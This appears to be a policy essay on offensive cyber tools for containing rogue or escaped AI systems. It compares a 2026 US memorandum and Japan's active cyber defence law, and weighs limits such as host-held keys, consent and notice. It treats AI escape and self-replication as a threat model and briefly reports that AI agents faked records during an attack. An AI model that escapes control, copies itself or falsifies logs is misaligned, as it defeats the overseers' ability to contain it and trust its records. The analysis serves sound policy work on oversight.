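Much of this is true. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment, showed more than 15 years ago that a state could sabotage a closely guarded foreign project. The hacking group Volt Typhoon shows that China breaks into networks well before it needs the access. A rival that already assumes the NSA is trying to get into its best laboratory will learn little from hearing that the NSA also worries about rogue AI.

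But if existing tools are good enough to make the new danger small, they may also be good enough for most rogue-AI emergencies, in which case the government would not need a new programme. To justify one, supporters have to name something it would add, and some additions would alarm a rival much more than others.

| Possible addition | Help against rogue AI | New threat to a rival |
|---|---|---|
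| Staff who understand AI systems, and contacts at developers and cloud companies | Considerable | Very small |
| Payloads designed for AI software, tested but not planted anywhere | Some | Moderate |
| Footholds in foreign commercial data centres | Some, if the rogue system happens to run there | Large |
| Agents that break in and choose targets by themselves | Uncertain | Large |

The reply works well for the first addition, because experts who can recognise a rogue AI and know whom to call would help in almost any incident, including those that hosts resolve themselves. It also works for the second if the government keeps its payloads in a test laboratory, although a rival would have to trust that it does.

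It works badly for footholds in commercial data centres. Intelligence agencies have no doubt entered some of these already, but they usually choose targets that hold information they want. A programme against rogue AI would have a reason to enter any data centre with enough suitable chips, including those of friendly countries and of companies that spies had not targeted before. The programme would still miss a rogue system running elsewhere.

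We can also infer little from existing tools about countries that don't have them. The United States could not easily object if India, Saudi Arabia or Brazil established footholds in American data centres and said they were worried about rogue AI. They could cite the Hugging Face attack as an American example.

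## Can such tools be kept to rogue AI alone?

In 2026 the United States and Japan each adopted new ways to disable other people's computers, and both promised limits. In August the United States set up a programme that lets vetted companies help hack foreign criminal groups. In October Japan's police and armed forces gained the power to enter and disable servers that attackers are using. Each government could use its new power against some rogue AI systems, though neither designed it for that purpose.

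A limit on a cyber tool can keep its owner from using it on the wrong target, and it can also convince a rival country that the owner won't. Convincing a rival is harder, because outsiders can't see whether officials follow a government's internal rules.

### Whom does the American memorandum let companies hack?

President Trump signed the memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* on 12 August. The White House fact sheet published with it lists ransomware, phishing and sextortion among the crimes that prompted the memorandum.

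Companies propose operations to the National Coordination Center, part of a federal task force on homeland security. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing. An operation can secretly collect information from a target's computers, or disrupt or destroy them. It is less clear who would do the hacking. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) that the directors may approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments", which suggests that officials might do it themselves.

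The target must be a foreign group that commits "cyber-enabled crime" against the US government, Americans or US interests. The group must not be part of a foreign government or "wholly operated under a foreign government's direction". Officials are to assume it has no such link unless clear intelligence shows one.

The text is narrower than a ban on attacking state-associated groups, which is how two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, read it. A gang that hacks for Russian intelligence and also robs banks for itself is associated with the state but not wholly run by it. In CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, the researchers stress that such overlaps are common in Russia, North Korea and China. They warn that working out a group's links could take months, by which time the chance to act may have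 gone. The presumption lets officials act before they know those links, at the risk of attacking a foreign government's hackers by mistake.

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Mayer Brown calls this the memorandum's one hard boundary.

The remaining safeguards are weaker. The government may require each company to put up at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. That might worry a small firm but not a large one. Companies must stop and report any activity that goes beyond what the directors approved, such as hitting an American's computer by accident. The directors must report on the programme every year, starting by 8 February 2027, but only to two White House officials. The public text doesn't require anyone to tell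 Congress. A classified annex may contain stricter rules, but these can't reassure a rival because it can't read them.

Experts raised further problems at an August panel held by the Institute for Security and Technology and summarised in its *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said that the memorandum creates no new legal authority and doesn't clearly limit which crimes count. Asked whether the government could use it to spy on foreign groups trying to influence US politics, he hoped that existing law would forbid this but couldn't rule it out. Nicholas Leiserson, of the institute, thought the programme could offer speed or careful coordination with other agencies, but not both.

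### Would the memorandum cover a rogue AI system?

A foreign gang that uses an AI agent to extort American hospitals would be a straightforward target. The directors could approve an operation against the servers running the agent, whether or not a person was typing the commands. If some of those servers were hacked machines in the United States, the government would probably also need a warrant like those police use against botnets.

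An escaped system doesn't fit the definition well, because it isn't a group of people. If it came from an American laboratory, it isn't foreign either. If it escaped from a private laboratory in Shanghai and attacked American companies, officials would have to argue that the laboratory was committing a crime it hadn't intended, or perhaps didn't know about.

The more worrying case is a foreign laboratory that still controls its AI. A Chinese company with state investors, government contracts and ordinary customers is not part of the government, and the government doesn't direct everything it does. Officials would therefore start by assuming that it was a legitimate target if they could accuse it of cyber-enabled crime. Stealing an American model's weights would surely count. Using false accounts to copy a model's answers might count too, since the memorandum doesn't define the term.

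The ban on dangerous effects wouldn't protect the laboratory much. Deleting its model weights or ruining a training run wouldn't injure anyone, and governments disagree about whether destroying data can be a use of force.

In practice, the government would be unlikely to use a programme for fighting fraud to attack a leading Chinese laboratory. The programme's procedures must include coordination with the State Department, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and at least one of them would probably object. But this safeguard depends on the judgement of American officials, which Beijing has no reason to rely on.

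### Who can disable a server in Japan?

Japan's parliament passed its active cyber defence law in May 2025. The law allows officials to act based on what a computer is doing rather than who is behind it. According to *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について*, an official overview by Japan's National Cybersecurity Office (2025), specially designated police officers can act when they find traffic from a cyberattack, or a suspected one, and serious harm to people or property may follow unless they act urgently. They can order whoever manages the computer to deal with the threat, or enter the computer remotely themselves to stop or delete the attack software.

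For a police operation against a server abroad, the normal procedure has several steps:

1. The National Security Council, a group of senior ministers, discusses the overall plan.
2. The police consult the foreign minister about each operation.
3. An independent commission approves it in advance.
4. The head of the National Police Agency directs the officers.

The council's own guideline, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), sets out its role. Nearly all operations would involve a foreign server, since 99.4 percent of the attack traffic that Japanese police observed in 2024 came from overseas addresses.

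Japan's armed forces can join in only if the prime minister orders it. The attack must be highly organised, come from abroad and threaten important systems such as those of the government or power companies. The military's skills or information must also be indispensable, and the commission that oversees the police must ask for or agree to the military's help. Separate rules cover attacks on the military's own computers and those of American forces in Japan.

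If there is no time to get the independent commission's approval, officers can act first and notify it promptly afterwards. The commission can then recommend changes but can't undo the operation. The bill, *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*, contains no similar exception to the requirement to consult the foreign minister. It also requires officers to tell the computer's manager what they did, unless this would get in the way of preventing harm or they can't find the manager.

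The law is only partly in force. According to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), the independent commission started work in April 2026 and the power to disable servers took effect on 1 October. The power to collect internet traffic without consent, which is supposed to help officials find those servers, may not take effect until November 2027, so for about a year Japan may be better at disabling servers than at finding them.

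Under the Japanese rule, a server that an escaped AI was using to attack a Japanese hospital would probably qualify, and nobody would have to establish who was responsible. A foreign laboratory's computers would not qualify unless they were involved in an attack. This makes the rule better than the American one at separating a rogue system from a rival's project, though hackers could still make a laboratory look guilty by routing an attack through it.

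| | American memorandum | Japanese law |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Foreign criminal groups | Computers involved in a serious attack |
| Who acts | Companies under government control, or officials | Designated police; sometimes the military |
| Who approves | Two directors inside the government | Independent commission, after the foreign minister's review for servers abroad |
| If time is short | No exception in the public text | Act first, notify the commission afterwards |
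| Is the host told? | No requirement in the public text | Yes, with exceptions |
| Who gets reports? | Two White House officials | The Diet, with a public summary |

### Could engineers build limits into the tools?

One idea is a payload that acts only on a particular model. Before doing anything else, the program would compare the files on the computer with a digital fingerprint of the rogue system's weights, and it would stop if they didn't match. The check would take seconds or minutes.

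Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, was designed to act only on specific targets. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) found that it had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, but its payload worked only where it found particular industrial controllers and motor drives. It was also programmed to stop spreading in June 2012. These limits probably prevented a lot of accidental damage, but they did nothing to reassure Iran, whose equipment was the target.

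An AI model would be harder to recognise. Changing a single number in the weights changes the model's exact fingerprint, so a criminal or the AI itself could easily evade a check that relies on it. A looser comparison would catch altered copies but might also match other companies' legitimate versions. With an open-weight model, even an exact match isn't enough, because the gang and thousands of honest businesses may be running identical files. The tool would have to identify the gang's deployment as well as its model.

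This limit is most useful against an escaped model whose developer supplies the fingerprint. It also makes an unreleased foreign model somewhat harder to attack, since a government would first have to see the model's weights. But once its spies had seen them, a programmer could swap the fingerprint in minutes. A rival could not rule this out even if it inspected the tool, because the owner might use a different version later.

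A payload could also be reversible, pausing a model instead of deleting it. Baldoni's article for CEPA would let hosts take reversible steps on their own systems, such as suspending a program, and a government tool could work the same way. Pausing would contain a rogue system without removing it, but an innocent owner could recover from a mistake within hours. A rival would be only slightly reassured, since repeated pauses could delay its project for months.

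A ban on persistent access would matter more, because hidden footholds make an emergency tool look like preparation for sabotage. The ban would add days or months to an operation against a host that refused to help, but would barely slow one where the host was willing. A rival that found a foothold would have proof that the other government had broken its promise, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the promise had been kept. The American memorandum instead allows surveillance operations that are meant to stay hidden and gather information for later attacks, and the public text sets no limit on how long they can last.

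The strictest technical limit is to build a tool that works only with the host's cooperation. For example, a cloud company could install emergency software on its own machines that needs two keys to activate, one held by the company and the other by the government. Because the software would already be in place, they could stop a rogue system within minutes. The government couldn't use it against a company that withheld its key. A rival could verify this limit well if its own engineers could inspect the software for hidden ways to bypass the keys. But the tool would be useless against a hostile host, and hostile hosts are the main reason to build offensive tools.

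### Who should control and approve the operations?

Both countries put civilians in charge. Police are more used than soldiers to justifying their actions to a judge, and have less reason to prepare for war. But a rival may not see much difference. Japan's police and military cyber teams work closely together in the same building. TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (2026) reported that, on the day the power took effect, a senior figure in the government compared it to "enemy base strike capability", Japan's term for the ability to hit missile sites in another country. That comparison makes a police power sound like a military one, which would not reassure a nervous neighbour.

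Police control may also leave the government without enough skilled hackers. The armed forces and intelligence agencies have most of the experience, so the government might have to set aside a rule excluding them in an emergency. Japan sensibly allows military help but requires the civilian side to request or accept it.

Requiring a warrant or independent approval for each operation prevents more misuse than civilian control does, because someone outside the team must review the evidence and can refuse. The American memorandum requires approval from two directors, but both belong to the government that wants the operation. In Japan, the prime minister appoints the commission's five members with the consent of both houses of the Diet. Neither the American directors nor the Japanese commission represents the foreign host.

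Approval takes time, and if a rogue system's copies doubled every hour, ten copies would become 640 during a six-hour review. Japan's urgency exception is meant for such cases, but almost any serious incident involving a self-copying AI would qualify, so the exception could become the normal procedure.

Governments could reduce the delay without removing the review. A judge or commissioner could be on call at night. Reviewers could also approve a detailed plan in advance, such as one to disconnect servers running a known escaped model, and leave officers to confirm that each server fits the plan. This would be faster, but the approval would then cover many operations, and a mistake in the plan could affect all of them.

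Reporting to the legislature doesn't slow the response to an emergency. Under an amendment by Japan's lower house, the independent commission must tell the Diet how many operations the police and the military asked it to approve, how many it approved, and how often they used the urgency exception to act without prior approval. If they had used the exception in 19 of 20 operations, the Diet would know that something was wrong. It couldn't tell from these numbers whether the targets were the right ones. Foreign governments can also learn a little from the public summary.

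The American system has no comparable public count. CSIS also asks which committees of Congress would oversee the programme, since it touches on justice, homeland security and intelligence. The programme may go unsupervised if each committee assumes that another is watching it.

CSIS wants the programme to succeed and proposes starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency. It also proposes that the government draw up a list of permitted targets and share it with the companies. The list would restrain the companies, but it wouldn't reassure rivals if it were secret, and publishing it would warn the criminals. The government could better reassure rivals by publishing a list of places it promises not to hack, such as AI laboratories and commercial data centres that aren't attacking anyone. It could break that promise, but an intrusion at a listed site would then be clear evidence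 of bad faith.

### What extra rules would AI agents need?

The American memorandum does not exclude AI agents, even though their operators might lose control of them. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, published in August, therefore proposes eight guardrails for any AI system that companies use under the programme:

1. Companies test the system thoroughly on realistic simulated networks.
2. Senior officials certify that it works properly and political leaders that its use is appropriate, and they explain their decisions to Congress.
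3. Operators monitor it in real time.
4. Operators can restrict it or shut it down, and have training in how to do so.
5. The system keeps detailed logs that nobody can alter.
6. The government narrows the list of targets to those where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.
7. Companies face stronger penalties for breaking their contracts or acting carelessly.
8. Companies report more fully when an operation goes beyond its limits, and the government informs Congress and, as far as possible, the public.

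These rules are good ways to keep control of the tool. Testing, monitoring and a working off switch would be valuable even against a gang everybody wanted stopped. The logs matter too, because OpenAI's agents faked records during the Hugging Face attack.

Testing and real-time monitoring would slow some operations down. The tests could take months, although companies could do them before any emergency. Monitoring limits speed more directly, because people can follow only so many agents at once. An agent built to work with minimal oversight and report back rarely, as the Army wants for ECHOTRIBBLE, could not easily meet the monitoring requirement.

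The guardrails do less to address misuse. Only the sixth limits who can be attacked, and it leaves the government to weigh the benefits and risks itself. A well-tested agent with perfect logs could still reliably sabotage a rival's laboratory. Public accident reports would be of some use to other countries, but they wouldn't cover the operations that went to plan, which would worry a rival more.

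### Do limits like these last?

Critics worry that a power created for rare emergencies will spread to other uses. This has happened in some documented cases, but in others the limits held.

The most relevant American case is the loosening of approval rules for cyber operations. In 2012 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, which required the president's specific approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which let the president delegate more of these decisions to the defence secretary. Supporters reasonably argued that the old process was slow, but the change did not need a vote in Congress, and both documents were classified. The August 2026 memorandum is also a presidential document, so a later president could drop its limits just as easily.

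In Germany, the power to hack suspects' devices spread from terrorism to ordinary crime. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that the state could secretly search a computer only to protect exceptionally important interests, such as human life. From 2009 the federal police could do so to prevent international terrorism. In 2017 parliament allowed investigators to hack devices in a much wider range of criminal cases. In June 2025 the court struck down the use of hacking to intercept messages in cases where the maximum sentence was three years or less.

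An expiry date eventually helped curb the US government's collection of Americans' phone records. After the attacks of September 2001, Section 215 of the Patriot Act made it easier for the FBI to demand business records in terrorism investigations. From 2006, a secret court interpreted it as allowing the government to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which the public learned in 2013. Because the power was due to expire in 2015, Congress had to vote on it again, and it banned the bulk collection. The wider power lapsed in March 2020, when the two chambers could not agree on renewing it.

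These cases mostly involve surveillance, and a few examples can't show how often powers spread. But they suggest that a limit lasts better when somebody outside the agency can enforce it. The German court could strike down part of a law, and Congress could end the phone-records programme by not renewing it. But the American limit failed for years while the programme was secret.

Japan will be an interesting test, because there is already pressure to widen its law. On 27 October, less than four weeks after the police gained the power to disable servers, the opposition leader Yuichiro Tamaki said the system might already be out of date. He argued that defenders' AI is restricted while attackers' AI is not, and proposed a revised "Active Cyber Defence 2.0", according to the Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起* (2026). On 6 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the responsible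 minister to study changing the law to let the government gather more information about attacks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (2026).

The proposed change is about monitoring, and nobody has yet removed the checks on disabling servers. At present the law covers only traffic that begins or ends abroad. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Regierung will das Kommunikationsgeheimnis im Kampf gegen Cyberangriffe aufweichen* that in early December the government was still examining whether to include traffic within Japan without users' consent. The government may have a fair case, since it can't stop attacks it can't see. But it was reconsidering the limit on domestic traffic a year before the main monitoring powers were due to start.

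Japan's prime minister must set how long each military order lasts and end it early if it is no longer needed. The law itself does not expire, although the government must review the monitoring rules after about three years. The public text of the American memorandum has no expiry date. An annual vote in Congress would be a stronger check than an annual report to the White House, and would not slow down any individual operation. But the power could lapse during a crisis, so a sensible law would let operations already under way finish.

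### What could other countries check?

Requiring consent from the host's government is the clearest limit, because a tool that needs it can't lawfully be used against that government's own projects. Japan doesn't always require consent. Its official overview argues that even if entering a foreign server violates sovereignty, the international law of necessity can excuse it when it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm the other country's essential interests. The American memorandum promises to respect international obligations, and Mayer Brown expects the government to settle the details in secret procedures. Consent could take days, or never come if the host's government is protecting the gang. Governments could shorten the wait by agreeing in advance that each may disconnect certain systems on the other's territory, such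 as those running a named escaped model. A rival can check this limit insofar as it decides whether to consent, though it could still suspect secret operations without its consent.

Advance notice is less demanding than consent. A government would tell its rival which system it was about to act against, and why. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988, promising each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches so that a test wouldn't be mistaken for an attack. A day is too long for a rogue AI emergency, but an hour's notice, or even a few minutes', would still help. The rival might use the warning to protect the gang. The AI might also read it, so the governments would need a secure line that they had tested. The rival could easily check the notice afterwards by seeing whether its engineers found intruders on any servers the message hadn't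 named.

Joint exercises held in advance should save time in an emergency. American and Chinese officials could practise tracing an imaginary escaped AI system, deciding who should switch it off and confirming that it had stopped, all without showing each other any hacking tools. An exercise can't prove that either country has no footholds in the other's networks, but it would give each side names and phone numbers, and some idea of what a real request for help would look like.

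Experts from several countries could form a shared response team, which would keep a common set of tools for finding and removing rogue systems and would enter a country only when invited. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, works in a similar way when a member asks for technical help. Britain invited its experts in 2018 to identify the nerve agent used in the Salisbury poisoning. If the team had both Chinese and American members, each side could watch what the other did, which is a stronger check than a written promise. However, neither country would give the team its best tools, because the other would learn how they worked. The team would also have to wait for each government's invitation, so a slow government would delay the response.

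Baldoni would start with allies, by having the United States and Europe adopt compatible rules for containing AI attacks and sharing information. That would be easier and could speed up many responses, but it wouldn't reassure China.

| Limit | Cost in speed | Does it bind the owner? | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload for one model | Small | Partly; the owner can change it | Hardly |
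| No persistent access | Large if the host refuses | Yes, if somebody enforces it | Only by finding a violation |
| Host holds a key | Small if arranged beforehand | Yes | Yes, on its own computers |
| Police control | Small to moderate | Partly | Hardly |
| Warrant or independent approval | Hours, unless approved in advance | Yes | Only through public records |
| Expiry date | None for each operation | Yes, if renewal needs a vote | Yes, but not whether secret work continues |
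| Reports to the legislature | None beforehand | Partly | Only what is public |
| Consent of the host state | Minutes to never | Yes | Yes, for operations it is asked about |
| Advance notice | Minutes to hours | Partly | Mostly |
| Joint exercises | None | No | Yes, but they prove little |
| Shared response team | Depends on the invitation | Only for the team's tools | Yes, as a member |

Independent approval and expiry dates restrain the owner best, if a court or legislature can enforce them. A government should want them for its own citizens' sake, but they do little to reassure a rival, which has no vote in that legislature and may not believe the owner's courts are independent.

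Limits would reassure a rival only if it took part in them, by holding a key, giving consent, receiving notice or joining the team. Most of these limits make the tool ineffective, or at least unlawful to use, against a host or government that refuses. A country can therefore build a tool that its rivals could largely accept, but that tool would mainly help with hosts that were already willing to cooperate. If the country also wants to break into a hostile host's systems, it should expect its rivals to treat that capability as a weapon, however carefully its own laws restrict it.
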